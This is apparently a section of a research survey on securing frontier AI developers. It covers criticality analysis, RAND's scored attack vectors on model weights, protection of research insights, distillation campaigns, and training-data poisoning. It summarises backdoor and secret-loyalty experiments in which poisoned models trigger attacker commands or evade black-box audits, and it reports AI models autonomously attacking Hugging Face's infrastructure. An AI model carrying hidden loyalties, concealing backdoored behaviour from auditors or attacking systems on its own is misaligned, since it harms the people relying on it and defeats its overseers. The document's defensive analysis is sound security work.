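If the goal is secrecy, the most critical systems are those that hold the weights or the keys that decrypt them. RAND took this view in its 2024 study of theft, calling the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. The code that grades safety tests would rank low, because a thief who copied it would still not have the model.

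If the goal is to know whether the model is safe, the grading code moves to the top of the ranking, because false scores could lead the developer to release a dangerous model. Theft of the weights would not make the test results less accurate. The system that stores the weights would still rank high, but only because someone might alter or replace them after testing. Restricting who can change the weights therefore matters more for this goal than restricting who can read them, which is the main concern when the goal is secrecy.

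In the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, a developer's security goals affect what it builds. The standard bases its requirements for buildings on US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Which of those rules apply depends on whether the developer wants only to prevent the theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also to prevent sabotage, threats from the models themselves and the theft of algorithmic insights. The network design is strictest around the weights. Systems that need direct access to them go into isolated enclaves, while experiments carried out by AI models run in a wider network that is also cut off from the outside. A system that did not touch the weights could therefore fall outside the strictest zone, even if it mattered greatly for judging a model's safety.

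A goal left out at the start is hard to add later, because the final review does not normally change the programme-level ranks, and those ranks limit everything below them. If "know whether the model is safe" is missing from the list of goals, a system that serves only that goal will stay near the bottom however carefully the engineers examine it. Paulsen and colleagues recommend analysing one objective at a time, or a few closely related ones, and note that recording a component's criticality to each project separately can be useful. A developer could likewise rank systems separately for secrecy and assurance, then see which ranked high on both.

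### Where AI security documents call for it

The main official provision for criticality analysis is control RA-9 in SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. Under RA-9, an organisation must identify its critical components and functions at chosen points in a system's development. Open Security Architecture's *RA-09 Criticality Analysis* lists the control in the moderate and high baselines, the standard sets of controls for systems whose compromise would do serious or severe harm.

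NIST's AI guidance mostly relies on RA-9 without explaining how to apply it. The preliminary draft of its *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) lists 106 desired outcomes and cites RA-9 as a reference for one of them, that an organisation understands and communicates which of its services outsiders depend on. The draft gives that outcome top priority for organisations securing their AI systems. In a separate draft outline, NIST (2026) began adapting the SP 800-53 controls to predictive AI, such as software that forecasts equipment failures. The outline does not propose adapting RA-9, but it assumes that organisations have already adopted the moderate baseline, which includes RA-9.

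Both documents are mainly for organisations that use AI. NIST also plans a set of controls for AI developers, but in October 2026 the project's renamed web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed it as a proposal.

Thiergart and colleagues write for frontier developers, but they ask for criticality levels only in an inventory of suppliers. Their draft has no section on risk assessment, the part of the NIST catalogue that contains RA-9. They say SL5 will need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, though, so a later version may well include RA-9.

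No frontier developer appears to have published a criticality analysis of its own systems, though developers do publish safety policies. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, these policies commit companies to protecting weights against more sophisticated thieves as models become more dangerous. The commitments reflect a judgement about consequences, but they take weights as the asset to protect without comparing them with grading code or monitoring logs. A developer might have made that comparison privately, because publishing it, like publishing an attack tree, would show attackers where they could do the most harm.

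### Limits of the levels

Criticality levels are usually ordinal, so they rank components without measuring how far apart they are. A "high" component matters more than a "moderate" one, but the levels don't show whether it matters more than three moderate ones. The smart-city planners ran into this problem with travel. Most individual disruptions to travel were rated moderate, but the group rated the whole category high because so many activities relied on it. That was sensible, but they had no rule for how many moderate ratings add up to a high one. Paulsen and colleagues also allow organisations to rank components by the number of scenarios that would affect them, which could place a component that matters in one catastrophe below one that matters in several minor incidents.

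Ordinal levels cannot replace the dollar figures in a cost-damage calculation, because adding ordinal levels together is meaningless. The NIST model lets analysts use measured quantities instead, such as hours lost or the cost of recovery. These would suit a compute cluster, where a developer can estimate the cost of a day's delay, but the harm from wrongly believing that a model is safe is much harder to estimate.

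The levels also depend on who assigns them. In its own AI profile, NIST calls setting priorities "a subjective exercise" that rests on field observations and expertise. In the smart-city example, each expert considered their own field critical to the project and refused to compromise, so the organisation turned to criticality analysis. People can also underrate what they own, as the engineers of the business software did. A researcher who wrote a short grading script for one experiment may not know that colleagues now use it to decide whether a model is safe to release. The final review should catch such errors, but only if someone taking part knows about the connection. Both of NIST's examples are invented, so they do not show how often a real review would succeed.

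## Theft of model weights and research methods

A criticality level shows how much harm a compromise would do, but not how an attacker could cause it. The fullest public accounts of how theft could happen are two RAND studies, one on model weights and one on algorithmic insights. Both list attack vectors, which are distinct ways of getting closer to an asset, and estimate which attackers could use each.

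### How RAND scored attacks on weights

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier developers, eight of them in security. The others were six government specialists in information security, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats.

The researchers gathered possible attack vectors from these experts and from the literature. They kept a vector if they found evidence that someone had used it in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real cases that had never become public. This left 38 vectors in nine categories. The list excludes poisoned training data because it rarely helps a thief reach the weights.

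Each vector has five scores, one for each grade of attacker from OC1 to OC5. A score of 1 means a single operation of that grade has up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. The scores are for attacks on a hypothetical average technology company with security at SL1, the lowest level. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remain. If a vector consists of defeating a particular defence, the experts assumed that the company had that defence.

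The table gives one example from each category. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists.

| Category | Number of vectors | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Social engineering, such as phishing | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
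| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Flaws in that system's code | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Extra, less secure copies of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Model distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planting portable devices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
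| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The percentages make the scores look more exact than they are. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some offered ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND therefore judged where opinion was centred instead of calculating averages, showed the experts its draft scores, and revised them after further comments and workshops. It overruled experts who called an attack infeasible for a grade of attacker that had already carried it out.

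A low score can still mean a serious risk, because attackers try more than once. An operation with a 10% chance of success gets a score of 1, but if attackers ran ten such operations independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 65%. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year.

An analyst also could not simply use the scores as leaf values in an attack tree and multiply them along a branch. When the experts judged a vector, they had already allowed for whether the attacker could carry out any other attacks that had to come first, so multiplying the scores would count those earlier attacks twice.

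### Attacks that only states are likely to manage

RAND counts eight vectors that are probably infeasible for attackers up to OC3, with a score of 1, but feasible for OC4 or OC5:

| Vector | What the attacker does | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional backdoors | Gets a hidden weakness built into the access control system | 2 | 2 |
| Model extraction | Works out weights from the answers to many queries | 2 | 3 |
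| Side-channel attacks | Infers secrets from a machine's power use, sound or radio emissions | 2 | 3 |
| Evading physical access controls | Gets past the barriers around a site | 3 | 5 |
| Penetrating hardware security | Defeats the physical protection of a device | 2 | 3 |
| Armed break-in | Enters by force | 2 | 4 |
| Candidate placement | Gets an agent hired | 3 | 5 |
| Organisational leverage | Puts pressure on the company as a whole | 3 | 5 |

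A ninth vector, military takeover, also fits the description, since it scores 2 at OC5 and 1 at every lower level. RAND presumably left it out of the count because even OC4 attackers score only 1.

A company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against these attacks. The experts also disagreed most about them. They mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but differed widely over physical access, human intelligence, supply chains and nontrivial access to networks. These four categories include six of the eight vectors. The experts disagreed especially sharply about side-channel attacks.

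Experts disagreed about model extraction, which some thought very easy and others obviously infeasible. Researchers with ordinary customer access have recovered the embedding matrix of several OpenAI models, but that is a small part of a model. The experts mainly agreed that nobody knew how feasible AI-specific attacks were in general. They agreed more firmly that insiders were a significant source of risk.

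RAND thought its scores might well be too low. Several national security experts said that most of the top-priority state operations they knew of had never become public, so a study of known attacks misses much of what states can do. Market prices can also be a poor guide to what an attack costs a state. Someone might estimate that breaking into a web browser costs $500,000, but a state that has already developed the tool pays much less to use it again, so an attack tree with market prices on its leaves would exaggerate the state's costs.

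### From scores to security measures

RAND's rule was to place each defence against an attack vector in the lowest security level whose matching attackers scored above 1 for that vector. Distillation, for instance, first reaches 2 at OC3, and SL3 is the first level to limit how many queries a user can make with one set of credentials. Side-channel attacks reach 2 at OC4, and SL4 is the first level with protection against the simplest of them.

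The rule was only a starting point. Even amateurs score 2 for planting portable devices, yet regular sweeps for unauthorised devices first appear at SL3. RAND adjusted the lists through repeated consultation, partly because some measures work only in combination. These are some of the results:

| Level | Examples of measures | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Multifactor authentication; basic security training; encryption of the weights where possible | Not specified |
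| SL2 | Weights kept only on servers, never on laptops; a log of every sensitive interaction; outside security reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Software interfaces that make weights hard to copy; approval by several people for sensitive actions; an insider-threat programme | 2 |
| SL4 | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is using it; vetting of investors | 4 |
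| SL5 | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use; suppliers limited to the company itself or extremely reliable sources | 8 |

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3. Above that, they disagreed about the whole approach. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Many independently stressed the value of modern, well-run basic infrastructure. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing should be a next step, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

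Experts also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave a system. Because model weights are such large files, a limit would slow their theft. At one megabit per second, copying a two-terabyte file would take about six months, which gives the company time to notice. Some experts considered a limit extremely useful and thought it would barely affect legitimate work. Others called it ineffective and said it would severely harm legitimate use.

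In general, the experts agreed more easily on which measures belonged in a level than on which ones contributed most to security. The benchmarks are therefore more useful as a checklist for finding gaps than as a guide to which measures to adopt first.

### What AI models have changed since 2024

When RAND did its study, an attacker who wanted a zero-day needed the skill to find one or the money to buy one. Prices ran from $10,000 to $2.5 million, and an amateur in RAND's scheme has $1,000 for the whole operation. That helps explain the score of 1 for amateurs.

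AI models can now find and exploit software flaws themselves. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic considers its model Claude Mythos powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks and at first released it only for limited testing. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an autonomous attack on its infrastructure in July 2026. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried it out.

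RAND had marked seven vectors as likely to change very quickly: social engineering, password guessing and all five AI-specific attacks. It did not mark zero-days, whose scores now look among the most doubtful:

- **Finding individual zero-days** scores 1 at OC1 and 2 at OC2. Both scores assume that skill or money is scarce.
- **Access to zero-days at scale** scores 1 at OC1 and OC2 and 2 at OC3. RAND had in mind states that learn of many flaws before the public does, for example through China's law requiring people to report them to the government first. A model that finds flaws by the dozen could give a criminal group a similar supply.
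- **Flaws in access control software** score 1 for the two weakest grades, although a model can search this code like any other.
- **Flaws in machine-learning software** score 1 at OC1 and 2 at OC2. RAND already thought this software less secure than most.

Higher scores here would also cast doubt on the benchmarks. RAND calls for four layers of security at SL4 because state attackers may hold many zero-days, and says an attacker with 50 is a very different problem from one with two. If criminals can now get dozens, the two layers at SL3 may not stop the attackers they are meant to stop.

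Developers can use the same models to search their own systems for flaws, and they usually have the models before anyone else does. RAND expects a security team to be able to find zero-days only at SL4 and above, but a company with a strong model could start sooner. The benefit is greatest for software the company can repair itself, because a flaw in a supplier's product stays open until the supplier fixes it.

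### Why research methods are harder to guard

A company can keep its weights in a few places and watch them. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's approach to algorithmic insights and found that insights are much harder to contain. They describe four properties that affect how easily an insight can leak.

The most obvious difference between weights and research insights is size. A limit on data transfers that would delay the theft of weights for months would not stop the theft of an idea that fits in a sentence. An insight's value is a poor guide to how easy it is to protect. Participants in the study's workshop said that something as important as the attention mechanism, the central idea behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

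An insight is also harder to protect when more people need it, since researchers and engineers can't apply a technique they don't know about. A training recipe may exist as code, as a document and in the memories of the people who developed it, so securing the code leaves two other ways to steal it. RAND's SL2 rule that weights must never be on a laptop removes a whole class of attacks, but there is no practical equivalent for ideas that people discuss and write down every day.

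The fourth property is how much outsiders can infer. A subtle training trick may leave no trace in a finished model, but anyone who used the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, could see the basic idea. Weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues require a company to secure the underlying models to a suitable level before it adds measures to protect insights.

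A technique that rivals will discover within weeks, or that works only for one kind of model, has little value to a thief, so it is not worth much effort to protect.

### People and compartments

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gathered the views of 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing, and interviewed eight experts in more depth. The experts judged whether each attack was feasible and whether defences could reduce it. The researchers converted the answers to a five-point scale and compared the two ratings to find security levels that were too weak or too strict. The ratings largely predate the AI models that cast doubt on RAND's earlier scores.

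The study lists 44 vectors in the same nine categories as before. Six are new:

- surveillance from outside the company's premises
- surveillance from inside them
- looking over someone's shoulder at a screen
- drawing information out of people in conversation
- former employees who take knowledge with them
- training data that an attacker has poisoned so that a company's model will leak insights

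The first five depend on what people know, say or display. The researchers say the other 38 vectors come from the 2024 study, although the two lists do not match exactly. For example, the newer list adds seduction and leaks through coding assistants, and omits distillation.

The experts worried most about human intelligence, the gathering of secrets from people, which often doesn't require a spy. Employees can give away secrets in casual conversation or conference talks, and research culture encourages them to share. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and weaknesses in open-source software. These attacks succeed mainly because of defenders' mistakes, so basic good practice does more to prevent them than expensive technology.

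Information can also leak through AI tools inside the company. A coding assistant that can read all of the company's code may show a researcher something from a project they have no permission to see.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that each person has access only to the parts they need. It becomes stricter over the five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, each of which also includes the measures for weights at the same level:

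| Level | How the company divides its insights | Examples of other measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No formal division | Software that detects intruders; private AI systems for internal tests |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it | Encrypted disks; exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Named compartments with access lists, codewords and separate confidentiality agreements | No personal devices for AI research; software that looks for unusual behaviour by staff |
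| ISL4 | Encryption and the operating system keep compartments apart, even from privileged users | False information planted to trace leaks; compulsory holidays, which may expose irregularities |
| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and compartments have separate supply chains | No remote work on insights; living quarters on site |

ISL4 divides research into compartments, so a foreign state's spy on the staff should be able to reach only one area. This is an advantage over trying to identify every spy, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider difficult. But compartments hinder research, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. They regard the ISL5 ban on working across compartments as particularly hard to reconcile with this need.

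The experts disagreed most about whether measures such as soundproof rooms and shielding against radio emissions justify their cost. Their backgrounds influenced their answers, perhaps because they were judging by the attackers they knew best. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that the measures were necessary or good value, while most from the intelligence community thought them essential against states.

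### How secure developers are now

The most specific public estimate comes from the *Financial Times*, which reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. The report relied on two unnamed people, so it is weak evidence, but it is consistent with what researchers have said. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that most frontier developers might already have many of the measures for the two lowest insight levels and could start on ISL3 immediately. A company just below level 3 could not reliably stop theft by organised criminals or its own employees, and one at level 3 would still lack measures designed for the eight attacks that only stronger attackers are likely to manage.

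RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. It cited a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

In the best-known recent incident, unauthorized users gained access to a model, but there was no report of stolen weights. On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg News reported that a small group from a private online forum had accessed Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The group had used the model regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity, and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof.

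According to Fortune (2026), one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used information from an earlier breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up, to help guess where the model was hosted. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. According to The Next Web, the company had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

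The closest match among RAND's vectors is "vendors with access to information", which RAND scores only 1 at OC2 and 2 at OC3. One success does not prove those scores wrong, since a 2 allows for a chance of up to 40%. But the incident shows that some attacks require few resources. The group had a contractor's access and some knowledge of how Anthropic named things. It needed no zero-day and, as far as the reports show, no large budget.

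### Distillation on a large scale

Distillation lets a rival imitate a model by training on its answers, without breaking into the developer's systems. It is also a standard, legitimate way for developers to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using distillation illicitly. It says they held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. OpenAI similarly told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, Just Security reports. In September, US agencies issued a warning about six Chinese firms, according to eSecurity Planet.

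Distillation is hard to stop because the queries can be spread across many accounts. Anthropic's figures work out to an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which is not much for a busy customer. RAND's SL3 measure, a limit on queries from each set of credentials, does little against someone who can open thousands of accounts, so the developer has to recognise that the accounts belong together.

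The campaigns also make RAND's score for distillation look low. RAND gave both OC3 and OC4 attackers a 2, or a 20–40% chance of success, but if the accusations are right, several companies were able to gather answers on a huge scale. That does not show how closely their models matched Claude, and a model trained on another's answers is usually weaker than the original. Distillation may be a good way to catch up on particular skills but not a full substitute for the weights.

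### What theft does to alignment assurance

If an intruder only copied the weights, the developer's evidence about its own model is still valid. The developer needs to confirm that the weights were not changed, because someone with enough access to copy them might also have had enough to alter them.

Part of a developer's case that a model is safe usually rests on how the company runs it, with filters on dangerous requests, monitors that watch for misuse, and the power to close an account. None of these comes with the weights, so the case does not extend to a stolen copy. RAND says that a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. The thief can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring, and can train it further to remove the caution the developer trained into it.

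Unauthorised use of a model on someone else's servers, as in the Mythos incident, is less serious than theft in one respect. A developer can't recall a stolen file, but whoever controls the servers can still cut off access and examine the records.

The developer's tests of the original model provide no direct evidence about a model distilled from it, which may have learned the original's skills without its restraint. The same is true of a model built with stolen research methods, although some methods could make it safer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to improve its behaviour. A rival who had stolen this technique before its publication could have made every later language model both more useful and better aligned.

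Stolen weights can also make the developer's own model easier to attack. A thief can experiment on the copy for as long as necessary, out of the developer's sight, to find inputs that defeat its safety training. Some of those inputs would probably work on the original too. The developer's test results would still be correct, but only as a measure of how the model held up against people without access to its weights.

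## Tampering with training data

Tampering with training data changes the developer's own model, whereas stealing a copy leaves it as it was. The developer may go on to test, release and rely on the model without noticing the change.

Altered data is harder to find than altered code. Software consists of written instructions, so a reviewer can compare two versions and find the line that changed. Training spreads what a model learns across billions of weights, so there is no single line that a reviewer could identify as malicious. Banerjee and Aarne note that security tools can flag a modified program, whereas poisoned data leaves no obvious trace in the finished model. RAND's *Model Manipulation*, an entry in a guide to attacks on machine learning, likewise compares altered weights with altered source code and warns that a manipulated model may misbehave without visible signs. It rates such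 attacks as moderately difficult and their consequences as high.

Crude changes to finished weights are easier to catch. Random changes, for example, make a model's error much higher than that of the snapshots developers save during training. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about an attacker who swaps in a different model, and they recommend checksums, short codes calculated from a file that change if the file does. But a checksum only confirms that the weights are the ones training produced, so it will still match if the training data was bad.

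An attacker can poison the data used in either pretraining or post-training. Pretraining uses a vast amount of text, much of it from the web, where an outsider can plant material without breaking into anything. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray" because the outsider cannot know whether the material will get past the developer's filters. Post-training uses a smaller set of examples to teach the model how to behave. These examples are mostly private, so the attacker usually needs inside access. However, an insider can study the filters, and the developer may check this data less carefully.

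### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish model sabotage, which makes a model worse, from model subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They divide subversion into three grades:

| Type of tampering | What the model does | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Performs worse or costs more to run | Experiments show that poisoned models predict text less well |
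| Subversion: ideological bias | Slants its answers towards a cause or country | Shown in experiments, including on commercial models |
| Subversion: basic backdoor | Misbehaves when a trigger appears | Shown in many experiments, though not by pretraining a frontier model; one reported case outside the laboratory |
| Subversion: sophisticated secret loyalty | Works out for itself how to advance the attacker's interests, in many situations | Conjecture; researchers have built only narrow versions |

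Bias is the easiest form of subversion to detect, because evaluators can ask the model about sensitive topics many times. Removing it is harder, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

Banerjee and Aarne expect ordinary capability tests to reveal sabotage too. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how the damage grows with the amount of poison. They trained poisoned models and matching clean ones, then compared their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly *C*ε^*a*, where ε is the poisoned share of the data and *C* and *a* are fitted numbers. Both fitted numbers were higher for larger models, so heavy poisoning damaged larger models more, but very light poisoning did not necessarily do so.

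If the training objective changed smoothly with ε, *a* would normally be 2. The poison would shift the weights in proportion to ε. A well-trained clean model sits at the bottom of its error curve, where the curve is flat, so a small shift would raise the error in proportion to the square of the shift. Halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. But the measured exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues suggest that this is because rare examples are important in language. Limiting the influence of extreme examples keeps out some poison but also loses useful rare cases. In their simplified model, the best compromise gives an exponent below 2, so small doses do more harm than the smooth formula predicts. They hypothesize that this extends to real language models.

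A developer that trains only one large model has no otherwise identical model trained on untampered data to compare it with, so it could mistake slight sabotage for a disappointing training run.

### How much poison a backdoor needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a roughly fixed number of documents was enough to poison a model. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, which for a large model is an impractical amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

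The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents were about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. If the attack had required 0.1%, the attacker would have had to plant about 260 million tokens. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on an existing model. In that case, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

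Gibberish output is easy to measure but of limited use to an attacker. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic safety training. Further training on clean data slowly weakened another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore cautions against concluding that 250 documents could teach a frontier model something as complex as stealing data.

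Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour. They trained three sizes of model on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. Each agent had 32 tries at every test prompt, and one bad command in 32 counted as a success for the attacker. These are the success rates after all the clean training:

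| Parameters | Trigger that occurs naturally in a user's request | Rare string planted in what the agent reads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor survived, and it was stronger in larger models. But the training data contained about half a million poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% in a matching run with the full amount. Those 2,500 documents were ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, yet the effect was much weaker, which suggests that complex behaviour takes more poison. Hu and colleagues did one training run at each lower dose, and none of these runs used the natural trigger, which was far more effective.

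Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether larger models are easier to poison. For *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were harmful. Larger models generally learned more of the bad behaviour. The trend was statistically significant for harmful answers and political bias, but not for a backdoor that put security flaws into code. Google's Gemma 2 models showed the opposite trend. The lowest share of harmful examples tested was 0.5%, about 3,000 times the share in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest models.

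*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studied poison placed in public discussions, which made models prefer one named entity to another. Ordinary fine-tuning removed much of the effect, especially in larger models. A 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of it, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the reverse. One possible reason is that clean examples can correct a preference that affects ordinary answers, but not a response to a trigger that those examples never contain.

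The fixed-number rule has also failed in at least one setting. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) used fine-tuning data to give models a hidden liking for a particular person, country or religion. In its tests, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000, so the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. A developer cannot take 250 documents, or any other published figure, as a general threshold.

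### The DeepSeek R1 case

The best-known case outside the laboratory is much less well documented. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, in 2025 by placing text in public code repositories. They say DeepSeek trained on the text and users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails.

They treat this as proof that such attacks are already happening, but their only source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, and they cite no independent check. To confirm the attack, someone would have to show that the text was in R1's training data and that the same model would have kept to its guardrails without that text. The case is a reason to take web poisoning seriously, but it is poor evidence of how reliably the attack works.

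### Keeping poison out

Provenance records show where data came from and who has changed it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the address and date of every web source and, for AI-written text, which model wrote it. They also recommend using storage that prevents overwriting, requiring several people to approve changes, and keeping copies in different places. These measures make it hard for an insider to alter a dataset quietly, but they do little against data that was already poisoned when the developer collected it from a web page, since its provenance record would still be accurate.

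Filters examine the content itself, but they have to be very accurate. Banerjee and Aarne assume that 250 poisoned documents could still backdoor a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. If a filter caught 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker would have to plant 250,000 for 250 to get through. At the average document length in Souly and colleagues' experiments, that is 420 million tokens, or 0.00042% of the data. (Banerjee and Aarne assumed shorter documents and got 0.00029%.) The filter would still be worth having, because the attacker would have to plant a thousand times as many documents. But it would also discard some harmless text, and if it discarded 1%, the developer would lose a trillion tokens.

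AI filters can miss poisoned data even when they are given a description of the attack. Draganov and colleagues gave a filter a full description of their attack, and it flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples. Their filters wrongly flagged about as much clean data. The filters did catch every example of a conventional backdoor. In most of the experiments, however, the attacker had written all of the fine-tuning answers, which is far more control than someone who plants web pages would have.

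The filters also need protection, because someone who knows how they work can design poisoned data to evade them, and someone who can change them can let it through. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing knowledge of the filters among teams and regularly checking that the filters catch known bad samples. They acknowledge that dividing the work could make the filters worse.

Thiergart and colleagues would also keep outside data in an isolated staging area until it has passed automated screening and human review. This keeps unchecked data out of the training cluster, but it helps only if the checks can detect poisoned data. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, so their draft requires investment in detection research. Human reviewers could read only a tiny fraction of a dataset with trillions of tokens.

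### Auditing the finished model

If poisoned data gets through, the developer may still find its effects in the model. A black-box audit examines only a model's outputs and behavior, while a white-box audit also examines its weights and internal activity. Draganov and colleagues tried several black-box methods. Direct questioning raised suspicion in every test of a model with a simple bias, compared with 30% of tests of a clean model. It worked much less well when the bias depended on a trigger.

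Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, gave auditors a harder problem. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters to be secretly loyal to one politician. They defined a loyal model as one that is more likely than the original to produce outputs that favour its principal, the person it serves, but only under a particular condition. Here the condition was that a user held extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, and the model then encouraged the user to act. It did so in about 70% of the conversations designed to elicit this behaviour, and almost never when the condition was absent or the politician was someone else.

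None of the five questioning techniques exposed the loyalty when auditors did not know the politician's name, even if they knew the condition. An automated auditor also could not reliably distinguish loyal models from ordinary ones. The samples were small, with 30 answers for each combination of model, technique and level of knowledge.

Examining the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another model rate random samples of 100 conversations for concern. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, seven conversations received the highest rating, and five of them were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, three received the highest rating, and one of them was poisoned. Finding even one poisoned conversation could prompt an investigation. But poison made up only about one in 600,000 training tokens for Souly and colleagues' largest models, so a random sample of 100 documents would almost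 certainly contain none.

White-box audits may do better, since earlier researchers detected some backdoored models with simple probes of their internal activity. Lamerton and Roger did not test such methods, and note that nobody yet knows whether probes would catch a model trained to evade them. Hu and colleagues favour checking actions before an agent carries them out. The agent has to issue a harmful command whatever the trigger, so a monitor can look for that command.

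### The dispute over secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne consider sophisticated secret loyalties the most severe long-term threat, because the model itself would look for ways to help the attacker and avoid discovery. They thought the models of the time lacked the intelligence, independence and awareness of their situation to do this. That is less reassuring now that OpenAI's models have attacked Hugging Face on their own.

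No one has publicly shown that poisoned data can produce such a model. Lamerton and Roger used about 60,000 training conversations to instil a narrow loyalty, whereas a simple backdoor in the same kind of model took fewer than 1,000. The loyalty was also fragile, appearing less often when an automated auditor ran the conversations. An attacker would probably need access to post-training, since Banerjee and Aarne are unsure whether text planted on the web could instil anything so precise. The loyalty might also spread further than the attacker wanted. One version of the 7-billion-parameter model favoured the wrong politician in up to 19% of the relevant tests, and such mistakes would make tampering easier to notice.

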